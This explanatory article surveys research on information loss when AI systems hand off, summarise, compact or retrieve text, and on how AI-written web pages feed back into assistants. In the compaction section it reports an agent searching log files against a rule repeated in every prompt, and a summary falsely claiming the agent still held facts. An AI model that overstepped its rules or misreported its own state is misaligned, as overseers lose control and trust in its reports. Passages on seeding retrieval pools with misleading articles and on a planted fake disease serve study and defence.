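A hand-off can reduce accuracy even when nobody plants an error. In *The Decomposition Tax*, Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026) measured how much accuracy pipelines of open models lost on mathematics problems because later stages could not see the original problem. They tested 21 models with 1 to 24 billion parameters on 200 problems from each of MATH-500 and GSM-Hard. In their main four-stage pipeline, the first stage reads the problem and lists the numerical quantities and what is asked. A later stage writes the arithmetic, and the last gives the answer in a fixed format.

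In the strict version, each stage after the first sees only the previous stage's output. In the full version it also sees the original problem, which is what re-grounding means. The model, the stages, their prompts and the limit on output length are the same in both, so the difference in accuracy is the cost of hiding the problem. Bu and colleagues call it the decomposition tax. For reference, they also gave each model the whole problem in a single call. The results on MATH-500 include the largest tax in their main tests, on Google's gemma-3-12B, and three newer models:

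| Model | Strict | Full | Single call |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-3-12B | 15.0% | 55.5% | 79.5% |
| gemma-4-12B | 45.0% | 82.0% | 86.5% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 55.5% | 78.0% | 81.5% |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 55.5% | 65.5% | 71.0% |

The tax was clearly above zero for 17 of the 20 models that ran this pipeline on MATH-500, and for 16 of 20 on GSM-Hard.

The full version also makes the input longer, which might help regardless of content. To test this, Bu and colleagues ran a placebo that kept the problem's layout and word count but replaced all but at most one word with blanks. The placebo carried at least 60% of the extra tokens, and accuracy on three models changed by −1.0, −0.5 and −1.0 points. They ran it only on GSM-Hard, so it does not directly cover the 40.5 points on MATH-500, though blanks seem unlikely to help there. In a related test, showing half of the problem's words recovered almost none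 of the full benefit, and showing three quarters recovered between 15% and 40%. Re-grounding a stage with excerpts may therefore help much less than showing it the whole source.

Much of the loss came from how one stage's prompt described its job. Take an invented problem: Ann is twice as old as Ben, and in six years their ages will add up to 48. A stage that lists the quantities might pass on "2, 6, 48; find Ann's age". Every number is right, but the next stage can't know what the 2 refers to. Bu and colleagues varied this instruction in a three-stage pipeline. They asked for either the quantities alone or the quantities with "every relationship stated between them", and for either a list or prose. The tax for gemma-3-12B on MATH-500, in percentage points, was:

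| | Prose | List |
|---|---|---|
| Quantities and relationships | 4.5 | 7.0 |
| Quantities only | 11.5 | 36.5 |

Asking a stage that writes a list to keep the relationships between items reduced the accuracy lost in the hand-off for all nine models on MATH-500 and for three of four on GSM-Hard. This change takes almost no extra effort and also makes the hand-off easier for a person to check.

When a developer can re-ground only one stage, a later stage can be a better choice than the earliest, even though everything later depends on the earliest. Bu and colleagues tested a pipeline in which an early hand-off preserved the problem and the next one condensed it. Showing the original problem to the stage after the condensed hand-off worked better than showing it to the stage before, for all seven models on both problem sets. For gemma-3-12B on MATH-500, re-grounding the stage after the loss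 recovered 23.5 of the 25.0 points that re-grounding every stage recovered, while re-grounding the stage before it made accuracy 2.5 points worse than no repair. The stage before the loss already had a complete restatement of the problem, and even with the original, it still had to write a condensed message that left things out.

Bu and colleagues also tried to predict from the prompts alone which stage would benefit most from being given the source. They fixed their predictions before running two new pipelines, and the rule failed. When the loss came at the first hand-off, giving the source to either of the two later stages they tested helped about equally. A developer who wants to know where a pipeline loses information therefore has to test it by giving the source to one stage at a time and measuring the result.

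These numbers may not carry over to other work. Both sets consist of math problems, which can become unsolvable if one condition is lost. On a non-mathematical task, two models lost less in all four comparisons. The models were also much smaller than the ones behind most commercial products. The strict version hides earlier stages' outputs as well as the problem, so it is harsher than pipelines that carry the whole history forward. The study is better evidence that the loss exists, and of where to put the source relative to it, than of how large the loss will be in a pipeline that drafts letters.

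### Where to put checks, and what they cost

Both studies support acting at the hand-off right after the faulty or condensed text, before another stage builds on it. In the water case, a program could compare the numbers in the summary with those in the laboratory report before the summary reaches the briefing tool, which could also receive the report itself. Comparing numbers would catch the 15, but it would pass a summary that left out that all the samples came from one school. Giving the briefing tool the report would supply that fact, but nothing would flag the omission if the model overlooked it.

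Checking only the form of a message takes less work but misses both kinds of failure. In an example from *Maat* (2026), a wrong insurance amount becomes a well-explained payout that the contract does not allow. A form check would miss this error because the data field holds a number, as it should.

A check at the end is still useful if it can block the output. *Exploring Robust Multi-Agent Workflows for Environmental Data Management* (2026) describes a working system that publishes scientific data. Fixed programs check the data at the hand-offs, a separate agent reviews the result, and people decide the risky or unfamiliar cases. Only the publishing agents can write to the public archive, and they start only after the earlier checks have passed. The argument for such layers is that if each of k checks catches a share q of errors, only a share (1 − q)^k gets through. This again assumes that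 the checks miss errors independently. When Singh and Pawar ran the same program three times, the first run caught almost everything that the three runs caught in total. A later check adds more if it works differently, for example by reading the source for omissions after a program has compared the numbers.

Checks also work better when the checker forms its own view before reading the text. Bu and colleagues cite an experiment by Konstantinou and colleagues (2026) in which software tests written by models found 25% of the faults when written independently of the code and 14% when written after it. For the water report, a second model could extract the lead level from the laboratory report without seeing the summary, and its value could then be compared with the one in the summary.

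The time and tokens a check uses depend mostly on the source. Singh and Pawar's three checks added about 0.9 seconds in total, against three to five seconds for each stage, because comparing numbers needs no model call. In Bu and colleagues' tests, the full version used a median of 1.17 times as many tokens as the strict one, but those tests used mathematics problems, which are short. Showing a 50,000-token filing to three later stages adds 150,000 input tokens to every report. Developers often put a summariser at the front to avoid that, so they have a strong reason to show the source only to the later stage that needs it most.

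False alarms may be a bigger burden than computing. Singh and Pawar's program flagged 266 figures with only one false alarm, but they had planted hundreds of errors in the reports. With a fiftieth as many errors, the program would have raised about five true alarms along with the one false one. People who have to look into each alarm may stop doing so carefully, particularly with a less exact check that lacks reference answers.

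Removing a hand-off is sometimes better than adding checks to it. Even the full version of Bu and colleagues' main pipeline was on average 12 points less accurate than a single call with the whole problem, and it was more accurate in only 17 of 104 comparisons. If a single call can read the whole source and do the work, a developer needs another reason to split the job, such as cost, access rights or a record of intermediate steps.

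All of this assumes that one developer controls the pipeline and can get the source. The summariser company and the agency can both open the laboratory report. The news site gets only the briefing, and the search company's assistant gets only the article, so neither can check the 15 against the source unless the text they receive lets them trace it to report 212.

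## What is lost when a summary is summarised again?

Suppose the summariser in the water case copies the 1.5 correctly. The laboratory report also notes that all the samples came from one school and that a second round of tests is due. The summary mentions the school but not the second round. The briefing leaves out the school too, and the news site's article gives the town's lead level as 1.5 micrograms per litre. The number is right at every stage, but the resident can't tell how little testing it is based on.

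Every summary leaves things out. A summary of a summary can draw only on what the first one kept, so a lost detail stays lost unless a later stage has access to the original text. Researchers have measured which details disappear, how quickly, and how much of the loss comes from repeated summarising rather than from shortening the text.

### A news article after 100 relays

A relay chain is an experiment in which models pass a text along, each seeing only the version before it. In *Lost Before Translation*, Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026) wrote a 195-word news article about a city's $4.7 million plan to renovate three libraries and marked 26 facts in it, including names, dates, percentages, quotations and hedges (words such as "likely" that limit a claim). They gave the article to Google's Gemini 3.0 Flash with the instruction "Share the important parts of this information with the next AI agent."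 They then gave the output to a new call of the same model with the same instruction, continuing for 100 steps. They ran the whole chain 100 times.

On average, 8.8 of the 26 facts remained. Two thirds disappeared within the first 20 steps, and the count then stayed close to nine. The text shrank from 195 words to about 50. Asking the model to present the final version to a human reader changed the average by only 0.1 facts. The model had only that version to work from, so it could not restore what earlier calls had dropped.

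| Kind of fact | Example from the article | Left after 100 relays | Half-life in relays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | Riverside | 100% | over 100 |
| Organisation | City Council | 50% | over 100 |
| Date | September 2026 | 35% | 7 to 57 |
| Vote count | 6–3 | 30% | 7 to 57 |
| Percentage, quotation, claim, hedge, duration | "likely to increase" | under 25% | 1 to 3 |

The half-life is the number of relays after which half of the chains still contain a fact of that kind. If a fact has the same chance s of surviving every relay, then s = 0.5^(1/h), where h is the half-life. A half-life of one relay means a 50% chance of surviving each relay, a half-life of three means 79%, and a half-life of 57 means 98.8%. After five relays, facts with these half-lives would remain in about 3%, 31% and 94% of chains. The fragile facts disappear almost at once, leaving mostly durable ones, which would explain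 why the count levels off. Few pipelines have 100 stages, but at these rates five are enough to lose most hedges and quotations.

In this article, the facts that were easily lost mostly came from the case against the plan. A councilman who voted no called the timeline unrealistic and said the budget was likely to increase, citing a parks project that had run 40% over. His claim, hedge, quoted words and percentage all belong to the kinds of fact that disappeared fastest. Ghafouri and Ferrara warn that a tentative claim may lose its hedge and read as a certainty. But the claims in this article disappeared as fast as the hedges, so the count of facts can't show how often a claim survived without its hedge.

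### Certainty, disagreement and emotion

To test directly how certainty changes, Ghafouri and Ferrara wrote ten short texts about artificial sweeteners and body weight. The most cautious called the connection speculative, and the boldest called weight loss a "mathematical fact". They scored each text's assertiveness from 0 to 10 and ran each through 100 chains of 100 steps. The scores started between 2.4 and 7.2 and all ended near 4.4, and the gap between the highest and lowest fell from 4.81 points to 0.60.

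Repeated summarising made cautious texts sound more confident and boastful ones less so. Toning down a boast is an improvement, but a reader of the final text can hardly tell whether the source presented a guess or an established result, because both end up sounding moderately confident.

The relays preserved disagreement less well. The researchers wrote a text that gave three views on how organisations should handle personal data and said that every approach has costs. After 100 relays, the texts retained an average of 0.91 views out of three, and only 59% still acknowledged a trade-off. The model had often reorganised the views into a framework with headings or numbered points, which presented positions people hold as factors to consider. Part of the measured loss may reflect changes in wording, because a view counted as present only if the text contained at least two of its keywords.

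Another study followed arguments for and against a policy. Each source text had four arguments, two of which earlier research on persuasion suggested people would find strong. The final texts kept 25% of the marked content of the strong arguments and 14% of the weak ones. When the model relayed each argument by itself, the weak ones survived about as well as the strong ones. Arguments for and against the policy survived at similar rates (19% and 20%), so the chains showed little political bias. But "weak" here only means that an argument comes to mind less readily. A planning official might well need to hear one of the weak arguments, that changing zoning rules from above reduces residents' say.

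To test emotion, the researchers relayed posts about changing jobs. After 100 steps, a model judge still recognised 96% of the anxious posts as anxious and 94% of the angry ones as angry, but only 32% of the hopeful posts as hopeful and 4% of the disgusted ones as disgusted. When the next step addressed a human reader, the share of anxious posts still recognised as anxious fell from 96% to 27%, and most of them now read as hopeful. A single call whose instruction named a different audience changed those posts far more than 100 relays had, so the number of steps is a poor guide to how much a text has changed.

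### How readers judged the relayed texts

Ghafouri and Ferrara then recruited about 200 people for each type of text and showed them either the original or a version that had gone through 100 relays and the final step. Readers of the original library article answered four factual questions with 81% accuracy, compared with 42% for readers of the relayed version. Among the relayed version's readers, 78% knew the size of the investment and 88% knew the level of public support, but only 2% knew how many jobs the project would create and 1% could name the councilman who opposed it.

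Overall, counts had survived well and percentages badly, yet these readers knew the percentage and not the number of jobs. A fact's importance to the story seems to matter as much as its type. The readers also seem to have all read the same relayed version. If so, these four figures partly reflect the choices made in that one chain.

The paper's most quoted result will probably be that people found relayed text more credible, which comes from the sweetener texts. On a seven-point scale, credibility rose from 3.78 to 4.42 for the very cautious text and from 3.42 to 4.31 for the very confident one, and readers thought the relayed texts' level of confidence more appropriate. But one original hedged nearly every clause and the other was a string of boasts, so readers may simply have preferred normal prose.

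People noticed losses in the other texts. They rated the relayed library article as less informative and the emotional posts as less genuine. Their agreement that a text on whether a university should host a controversial speaker presented both sides fairly fell from 6.46 to 4.46. Their support for hosting the speaker hardly changed, though they were less confident in it. The evidence that relaying makes a text more trusted therefore covers one topic. There is stronger evidence that readers learn less from a relayed text, which fits the count of lost facts.

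### Repetition or shortening?

The final library article had about 26% of the original's words and 34% of its marked facts, so it had more marked facts per word than the original. Anyone cutting the article to 50 words in one step would also have dropped most of the 26 marked facts. Ghafouri and Ferrara didn't compare their chains with direct summaries of the same length, so their figures mix the effect of shortening with the effect of repeated summarising.

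An older experiment with people, reported in *Message Distortion in Information Cascades* (Horta Ribeiro, Gligorić and West, 2019), separated the effect of repeated summarising from the effect of shortening. Paid online workers shortened 16 abstracts of about 2,000 characters from the *New England Journal of Medicine* in five steps, to 1,000, 500, 250, 125 and 64 characters, each worker seeing only the previous summary. Other workers shortened the original directly to each of those lengths, so any difference between the two groups at a given length comes from the repetition.

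Chains of summaries did worse than direct summaries, especially on a study's conclusion, which they represented correctly about 25 percentage points less often. Details about the participants held up better. One abstract reported that coffee drinkers died more often, but that the association reversed once the researchers accounted for smoking. In one chain, this qualification became harder to follow with each summary, and the final 64-character summary contradicted the finding.

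Summarising again sometimes helped too. Workers who started from the best summary of the previous step kept most kinds of fact at least as well as those who started from the original, but they kept the conclusion less well. A clear 500-character text is easier to shorten than an abstract full of jargon, so a chain of models might also benefit from a good first summary. But workers who started from the worst summaries lost more than those who had the original, and nobody in a chain can tell whether the summary they received is good or bad.

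Horta Ribeiro and colleagues also tracked key phrases separately from facts. Phrases that had survived several rounds of summarising became more likely to survive the next, while facts that had lasted as long became less likely to. For example, the words "coffee" and "mortality" can remain in a text after the relation between them has changed.

Repeated translation causes the same kind of loss without any shortening. *LLM as a Broken Telephone* (Mohamed, Geng and colleagues, 2025) tested small models with 7 or 8 billion parameters by having them translate short English documents into another language and back 100 times. On news articles, factual accuracy fell four to five times faster through Thai than through French. One article reported that slabs falling off a lorry had wrecked a passing car worth £50,000. After ten rounds through Thai, the sum had become a $50,000 fine for a bus, and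 after 100 it was compensation paid to a small car that a rock had hit. A program that looked only for the number 50,000 would have found it every time. Current models translate far better, so the speed of the decay is out of date, but the example still shows that a number can survive after the statement around it has changed.

### How much a single summary already changes

If each relay drops half of the remaining hedges, then much of the harm comes from the first summary, and a person who reads just one AI summary is exposed to it too. The experiment with people also suggests this. When workers cut an abstract to 125 characters in a single step, 83% of the statements that contradicted the original concerned the conclusion. That percentage is based on few cases, because contradictions were rare, and it describes people working under a severe length limit.

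The closest evidence on current models comes from agents. For *CompAct-Bench*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected 200 tasks in web research, programming and office work that an agent had solved in all three attempts. They stopped a successful run partway, had a model compress the agent's history to a tenth of its length, and made the agent finish from the summary. Across twelve summariser models, the agent finished 56.7% of the tasks on average, and 68.5% with the best summariser, Claude Opus 5.

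In some failures, the summary left out work the agent had already done, so the agent repeated it until it ran out of permitted actions. In others, the summary presented tentative evidence as settled, and the agent stopped too early. A researcher who wrote "this may be the right company, check the founding date" and later read "the company is X" would stop checking too.

The drop from 100% to 56.7% exaggerates the harm. An agent that solves a task four times in five has a 51% chance of passing a filter that requires three successes in three attempts, so the agent would have failed some of these tasks even without compression. The agent was also allowed only as many further actions as the successful run had needed, so it had no spare actions for looking anything up again. The programming histories averaged between 2,300 and 5,500 tokens when Chen and colleagues compressed them, so the summaries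 were only a few hundred tokens long, much shorter than those agents normally write for themselves.

None of these experiments measured how often a single summary overstates a finding. Together they make it likely that qualifications are lost early in a chain of summaries, but measuring the rate of overstatement in AI summaries of medical papers, for example, would require a separate test. The sweetener texts also show that models sometimes correct an overstatement in the source.

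### How an agent comes to rely on its own summaries

An agent that works for hours with repeated compaction passes information to itself through a chain of summaries. After the first compaction, it works from the summary, sometimes with standing instructions and recently opened files that the software has reloaded, and new messages and results accumulate after the summary. When the context window fills again, the model summarises the old summary together with the new work. It no longer sees the original history, so a decision that the first summary left out can't appear in the second. Each time, older material also competes with newer work for space in the summary.

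Competition for space with newer text alone could remove most of an earlier summary's content. If a summariser shortens everything to a sixth, a conversation of 60,000 tokens becomes a summary of 10,000. After another 60,000 tokens of work, the model summarises all 70,000 tokens, and if it treated all text alike, the original conversation would be left with about 1,667 tokens. A third round would leave it with about 278.

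Dennis, Shabahang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Inference-Only Deployment*, tested a setup very close to repeated summarisation. They generated ten programming conversations of 50,000 to 65,000 tokens and wrote 1,146 questions about details in them. After each round of compaction, they added about 60,000 tokens of new work on the same project and asked the questions again. A small model, Qwen2.5-7B, answered 90.1% correctly with the full conversation in view, 43.2% after one round and 36.8% after three. It got 11.8% right by guessing with no context, so after three rounds about a third of the improvement over guessing remained.

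As in the library chains, most of the loss came in the first round of summarising. Recall fell by only 6.4 points after that, whereas almost nothing would have been left by the third round if the summariser had treated all text alike. Details that made it into one summary evidently had a good chance of making it into the next. The small model also had to find those details among a lot of newer text, which could have lowered its score. But it did well on a full conversation of similar length, so the summaries probably account for most of the drop.

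### Three results that seem to disagree

Other researchers have found both much worse and much better retention.

| Experiment | What had to survive | Form of the memory | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dennis and colleagues | Details from long programming conversations | A summary at a sixth of the length, three times over | 36.8% of questions right |
| Saha | Ten facts that the agent saw once | An automatic summary, 108 times over | None of the ten in 106 summaries |
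| Sourati and colleagues | Values the agent had computed for its current question | A form with a place for computed values, rewritten after every step | 92–100% of values kept by most models |

Saha (2026), in *Delivery, Not Storage*, had an agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5 read 64 source files from a large software project. At the start, the agent saw ten invented facts, such as a build-freeze code and a rollback deadline, in a file that Saha then deleted. The first summary contained none of them. One of the agent's searches then happened to bring the list back into view, and two later summaries contained all ten facts before the list disappeared again. Every summary contained either all ten or none, which suggests that the summariser kept or dropped the list as a whole.

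In *Same Context, Different Agents*, Sourati, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave seven models questions to answer from files, databases, documents and the web. In one version, instead of its full history, the agent carried a short working memory that it rewrote after every step. The memory had fixed sections for the goal, the work done, the open items and the computed values with their evidence. On one set of business questions, most models kept 92% to 100% of the computed values after each rewrite.

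Differences in the test conditions explain much of the gap. The agents in that experiment knew which question they were working on, so they could tell that a computed value mattered, and the form had a place for it. Saha's ten facts had nothing to do with the files the agent was reading, so a summariser trying to help with that work had little reason to keep them. The test by Dennis and colleagues falls in between, because its questions covered the whole conversation and the summariser could not know which details would come up.

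Their results by type of detail fit this explanation. The user's general preferences, such as asking before deleting anything, apply to almost any future task. For these, compaction kept about half of the full conversation's improvement over guessing, compared with about 29% for facts about the particular project.

The studies also measured survival differently. Sourati and colleagues checked whether a value was still in the memory, while Dennis and colleagues asked a small model to answer questions from it. Even if most values survive each rewrite, the total loss can be large. If a value has a 92% chance of surviving each rewrite, only 43% of values survive ten. That does not seem to have happened here, since compaction changed the average accuracy of each group of models by at most two points. The studies also used different models, from Haiku 4.5 to GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, and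 no one has run all three tests on the same model.

Even when its memory kept a value, the agent did not always rely on it. With compaction on, GPT-5.5 kept checking answers it already had, so 42% of its runs on the business questions went past 100 model calls, compared with none without compaction. In one case it recorded the right answer by its ninth call, then took about 300 more actions to verify it, even though its memory held both the answer and the evidence for it.

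### Keeping the original within reach

*What to Keep, What to Forget* (Colaco and Lahjouji, 2026) calls a memory reversible if the system can recover dropped content when a later question needs it. An agent that moves its history to a searchable archive has a reversible memory, but one that overwrites its history with a summary does not.

They use a result from information theory to show why irreversible memory must fail at some point. Suppose an answer carries H bits of information, the memory holds B bits, and there are N possible answers. The chance of a wrong answer is then at least (H − B − 1)/log₂N. If the answer is one of 1,024 equally likely codes, H is 10 bits, and a memory that has kept only 4 bits will be wrong at least half the time.

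A summariser that knows the question can use all its space for the one code the question asks about. If the question could be about any of twelve unrelated codes, it needs room for all twelve, or 120 bits. Colaco and Lahjouji estimate that not knowing the question adds roughly the number of bits needed to identify it, which is only 3.6 for twelve questions and far too low for unrelated facts.

Agents seldom come near this limit, however. Saha's ten facts took up about 240 tokens in a context of 100,000, so the summariser had ample room for them. It left them out because nothing marked them as important. In such cases access to the original would help, but a longer summary might not.

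Colaco and Lahjouji had a very small model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, read a long document containing twelve facts. When it periodically replaced its memory with a summary, it later recalled between 33% and 56% of them. When it kept the document in an archive and fetched the relevant part for each question, it recalled about 95%, however often it summarised its memory. The questions asked directly for the planted facts, so the right passage was easy to find. In real work, an agent first has to realise that something is missing, and a fluent summary contains no sign of the gap.

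Agents often don't consult the stored material available to them. In a separate programming test, Saha stored four relevant notes for an agent and gave it tools and guidance for reading them, but the agent never used them in 114 turns. This agrees with the finding that agents reopened files far more often after a method that deleted old material than after one that summarised it.

In the long file-reading run, however, the agent recovered all ten facts when the last instruction asked for them. It searched the software's own log files, breaking a rule repeated in every prompt. The loss had been irreversible only because the software gave the agent no approved way to read the full record, which was on disk throughout. If nobody had asked for the facts, the agent's next summary would have been just as empty.

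Some work leaves a record outside the agent's history. In tests by Chen and colleagues, a programming agent could see its earlier changes in the files, and its success rate rose from 64.0% when compaction came a quarter of the way through the work to 86.1% when it came at three quarters. A web research agent had its evidence only in its history, and its success rate fell from 52.9% to 34.6%. An agent can therefore protect itself by writing its findings to a file as it works, provided that it reads the file again.

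### Storing facts as records

Software can also keep chosen facts outside the summary and reinsert them, so the agent doesn't have to decide to look them up. Saha repeated the file-reading run with the ten facts in a small store, and the software inserted all ten after each of 138 compactions. All ten appeared in the agent's final report, although 85 of the 138 summaries contained none of them.

Each arrangement had only one run, and Saha built the software under test and chose the facts in advance. The rest of the agent's knowledge decayed as before. The agent lost track of which files it had read, skipped two parts of the job and invented a numbering scheme that reached "Phase 52: Files 203–206" in a job with 16 phases and 64 files. The summaries then carried this scheme from one compaction to the next. In an earlier trial, the first summary included a statement that the agent still held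 all ten facts, but the summary contained none of them.

Dennis and colleagues went further and trained the stored facts into the model's weights overnight. Their pipeline had Claude Sonnet 4 extract facts from the full transcripts and write practice conversations about them. The trained model answered 80.4% of the questions with no context, compared with 36.8% from the summaries. Claude Sonnet 4 had also picked the details for the test, which probably favoured facts it would extract. An error stored this way is as hard to trace as any other that passes through training.

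### Telling the summariser what to keep

Ghafouri and Ferrara used only one neutral instruction, so their results don't show how much asking the model to keep hedges and sources would help. Other experiments suggest that wording matters a lot. In one, naming a human reader in the prompt was enough to turn anxious posts hopeful. In the mathematics pipelines that Bu and colleagues tested, asking a stage to keep the relationships between quantities reduced the losses. Mohamed and colleagues reduced the drift in repeated translation with a stricter prompt and less random word choice, but could not stop it.

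Copying also seems safer than paraphrasing. Horta Ribeiro and colleagues found that, among human summaries of similar quality, those that kept more of the original's key phrases lost less of their content in later steps. For a model, that would mean copying "likely to increase" word for word, along with the speaker's name, even if the summary has to drop something else. A fixed template like the one in the experiment by Sourati and colleagues makes this easier to enforce, because a program can check whether the field for a source or qualification is empty.

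These remedies preserve whatever enters the memory, including errors. If the figure for lead is stored as 15, the software will return 15 after every compaction. Saha's software labels each note as unverified and warns the agent if the file it refers to has changed since the note was written. For the water agency, it would be more useful to store the laboratory report's number beside the figure.

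## What happens when AI text comes back through the web or through training?

Once the water agency publishes its briefing, it can't use checks inside its own pipeline to recall the figure of 15. Anyone can copy the figure, and it can return to AI systems through retrieval or training.

### How one mistake comes to have two sources

Suppose the resident in the water case runs a neighbourhood website, has a model turn the assistant's answer into a post, and publishes it without linking to the news site's article. A month later a second resident asks another assistant, which retrieves both the article and the post and replies that two sources report a level of 15. Both citations are genuine and both pages contain the figure, but it comes from the same lost decimal point.

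A second source should count for much more if it is independent. Suppose the second resident initially thinks the lead level is equally likely to be above or below the limit, and that a typical source gets this right 90% of the time. One page reporting a level above the limit raises the probability to 90%. Two independent pages raise it to 0.81/(0.81 + 0.01), or 98.8%. If the second page copied the first, the probability should stay at 90%. The assistant can't tell these cases apart, because nothing on the neighbourhood site links its post to the article.

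Assistants also fail to identify original sources that do exist. For Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*, published in March 2025, Klaudia Jaźwińska and Aisvarya Chandrasekar gave eight AI search tools excerpts from 200 news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and URL. They chose excerpts that returned the original in the first three results of an ordinary Google search, but several tools invented links or cited copied and syndicated versions. Newer tools have since replaced those tested, but a reader who follows a citation to a copy still has to find the original.

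### How often assistants cite AI-written pages

The 16% that Allaham and Diakopoulos reported for four assistants is at the low end of published estimates. In *RAG Collapse*, Druck and Smith ran a detector over the pages that ChatGPT cited for about a thousand questions. The detector classed 38.9% of the pages as wholly or partly AI-written in January 2026 and 42.7% in June. Allaham and Diakopoulos found 7.3% for ChatGPT.

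The choice of questions explains part of the gap. Druck and Smith mostly used questions that compare products, places or people, such as the best restaurants in a city. The June share was 45.8% for these and 27.5% for more general questions. Allaham and Diakopoulos asked about politics, health and the environment, and a third of the citations to the 25 most-cited sites went to government sites. They also used a different detector and left out pages it rated only "possibly AI". Their figure for ChatGPT is probably also too low because they divided the flagged pages by all the pages ChatGPT cited, including those whose text they could not extract. If ChatGPT's pages were as hard to extract as the average, the share among readable pages would be about 10%.

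Blocking a few bad sites would not remove much. Of the pages that Allaham and Diakopoulos flagged, 97.1% came from outside the 25 most-cited sites, and two thirds of the sites with a flagged page had only one. The 35 sites with the most flagged pages, which included Reddit and a US government archive of medical papers, accounted for about a quarter of the total. The two researchers also searched 200 flagged pages and found no notice that AI had helped write them.

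Visokay and colleagues sorted sites into six tiers by how many well-linked sites link to them. In August 2026, 11.6% of pages in the top tier contained AI text, compared with 27.5% in the bottom tier of small businesses, local organisations and personal sites. The difference hardly changed when they adjusted for language, page length and type of domain. An assistant that answers an unusual question from little-known sites is therefore more likely to find AI text, and there may be no well-known site on the same question to check it against.

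### Does search favour AI text?

Many search systems use a retriever, a model that turns the question and each passage into a list of numbers and ranks passages by how well their lists match the question's. Researchers test whether retrievers favour AI text by mixing human-written passages with AI rewrites that have the same meaning and checking which version ranks higher.

Huang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text*, tested whether 13 retrievers favoured human or AI text on 14 datasets. Their score is the human share of the top five results minus the AI share, with higher ranks counting for more. A score of −0.1 means a split of 45% human to 55% AI. Five of the retrievers were trained on large sets of questions paired with passages that people had marked as relevant. All five favoured AI text on all 14 datasets, with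 scores from about −0.01 to −0.34. The other eight showed no shared preference for human or AI text.

The researchers then further trained three retrievers that had been trained without such labels, using MS MARCO, a widely used set of labelled questions and passages. All three shifted towards AI text. Contriever's score on that dataset fell from +0.280, a clear preference for human text, to +0.012. In *Training-Induced Bias Toward LLM-Generated Content in Dense Retrieval*, Xion and Nejdl (2026) saw Contriever's preference reverse on two other datasets after the same kind of training. They also found that a retriever trained on AI-written passages came to favour AI text strongly, so the bias could grow if search companies train retrievers on the recent web without filtering it.

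It is less certain why labelled training has this effect. Huang and colleagues found that passages marked as relevant in MS MARCO are more predictable to a language model than the rest. AI text also tends to be more predictable, so a retriever could learn to treat predictable wording as a sign of relevance. But predictability correlated only slightly with the retrievers' scores, between −0.02 and −0.03. Xion and Nejdl measured predictability with the retrievers' own internal representations and found that it matched relevance about as often as chance. The preference therefore seems to be learned, and developers can reduce it by rebalancing the training examples, as Huang and colleagues did. But predictable wording probably explains only a small part of it.

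A retriever's slight preference may matter less than the number of AI pages and the care taken to make them rank. In *Retrieval Collapses When AI Pollutes the Web*, Yu, Kim and Kim (2026), who work at the search company NAVER, collected ten pages from Google for each of 1,000 questions. They had GPT-5-nano write articles from random combinations of those pages, told it to write like a specialist in search ranking, and added the articles one at a time. The table shows the results for BM25, an older method that ranks pages by the words they share with the question and needs less computation.

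| AI share of all pages | AI share of top ten | AI share of citations | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 68.2% |
| 33% | 42.9% | 56.1% | 69.5% |
| 50% | 68.1% | 76.8% | 69.1% |
| 67% | 81.0% | 87.0% | 67.7% |

AI articles were over-represented in the results and even more so in the citations, while accuracy hardly changed. The AI articles contained the correct answer in 66.8% of cases, compared with 51.7% for the Google pages, so their over-representation is not clear evidence of unfair ranking. But the answers had less independent support, because most of the pages they cited were rewrites of the same ten originals. If those ten had shared a mistake, the rewrites would have repeated it.

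Yu and colleagues also tested misleading articles in which a model had replaced facts with plausible wrong ones. Once these made up half or more of the pool, BM25 gave them about 19% to 24% of the top-ten places, but the answering model cited almost none of them. A ranker based on a language model excluded nearly all of them. These results are reassuring about crude pollution, but the misleading articles did not draw on the original pages, so the systems may have rejected them because they matched the question poorly, not because their facts were false. A careful article based on the agency's briefing would match the resident's question closely and still contain the 15.

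### Models that retrieve their own answers

In a stricter version of the loop, a model retrieves pages written from its own earlier answers. Druck and Smith simulated this with models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They gave a model about five to ten real web pages, asked it the same question ten times, turned one of the answers into an article, and added that article to the pages for the next round. In the most realistic version, a search tool chose what the model saw from a pool of the original pages and the new articles.

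Of 1,528 simulations on 1,019 questions, 79.6% ended in what the researchers call collapse. For a comparison question, such as the best video games of all time, collapse means that all ten answers named the same games. For a general advice question, it means that all the answers they compared were paraphrases of one another. Before any of the model's own articles were added, 2% to 7% of the comparison questions and 7% to 32% of the advice questions had already collapsed.

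Collapse often began after a single page had been replaced with the model's own article. In the version that replaced one page per round, 22.8% of the comparison questions had collapsed by the second round, close to the 28.7% when the model's own articles had replaced every page. The models cited their own articles more often than those articles' share of the pages would predict, even after Druck and Smith controlled for the articles' quality.

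Chance partly determined which answer came to dominate. Nine runs of the Twitch streamer question ended with nine different sets of names. For the video game question, *Half-Life* appeared in every answer at the start of the run and in none by round ten.

The simulations measured sameness rather than truth, since Druck and Smith left out questions with one correct answer. The simulations also added no new human writing to the pool, which makes collapse easier. Even so, a single article had nearly the same effect as full replacement, so a loop could change what an assistant recommends without a web full of AI text.

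### Three cases

The best-documented case began with a human hoax. Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake* recounts how Almira Osmanovic Thunström of the University of Gothenburg and her team invented bixonimania, an eye condition they attributed to screen use. In early 2024 they published two blog posts and two papers on a server for research that has not been peer reviewed. The lead author's name translates roughly as "lying loser", the acknowledgments included colleagues at the Starship Enterprise, and one paper stated that all of it was made up.

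In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot called the condition "intriguing and relatively rare", Google's Gemini attributed it to excessive blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might fit. Some of these answers went to users who had asked only about discoloured eyelids. The short delay suggests that the assistants found the papers by searching, since developers rarely release a model within weeks of collecting its training data. Some scientists then cited the papers, apparently without reading them. The server has since removed both papers, but an assistant that later finds an article citing them may treat it as a second source.

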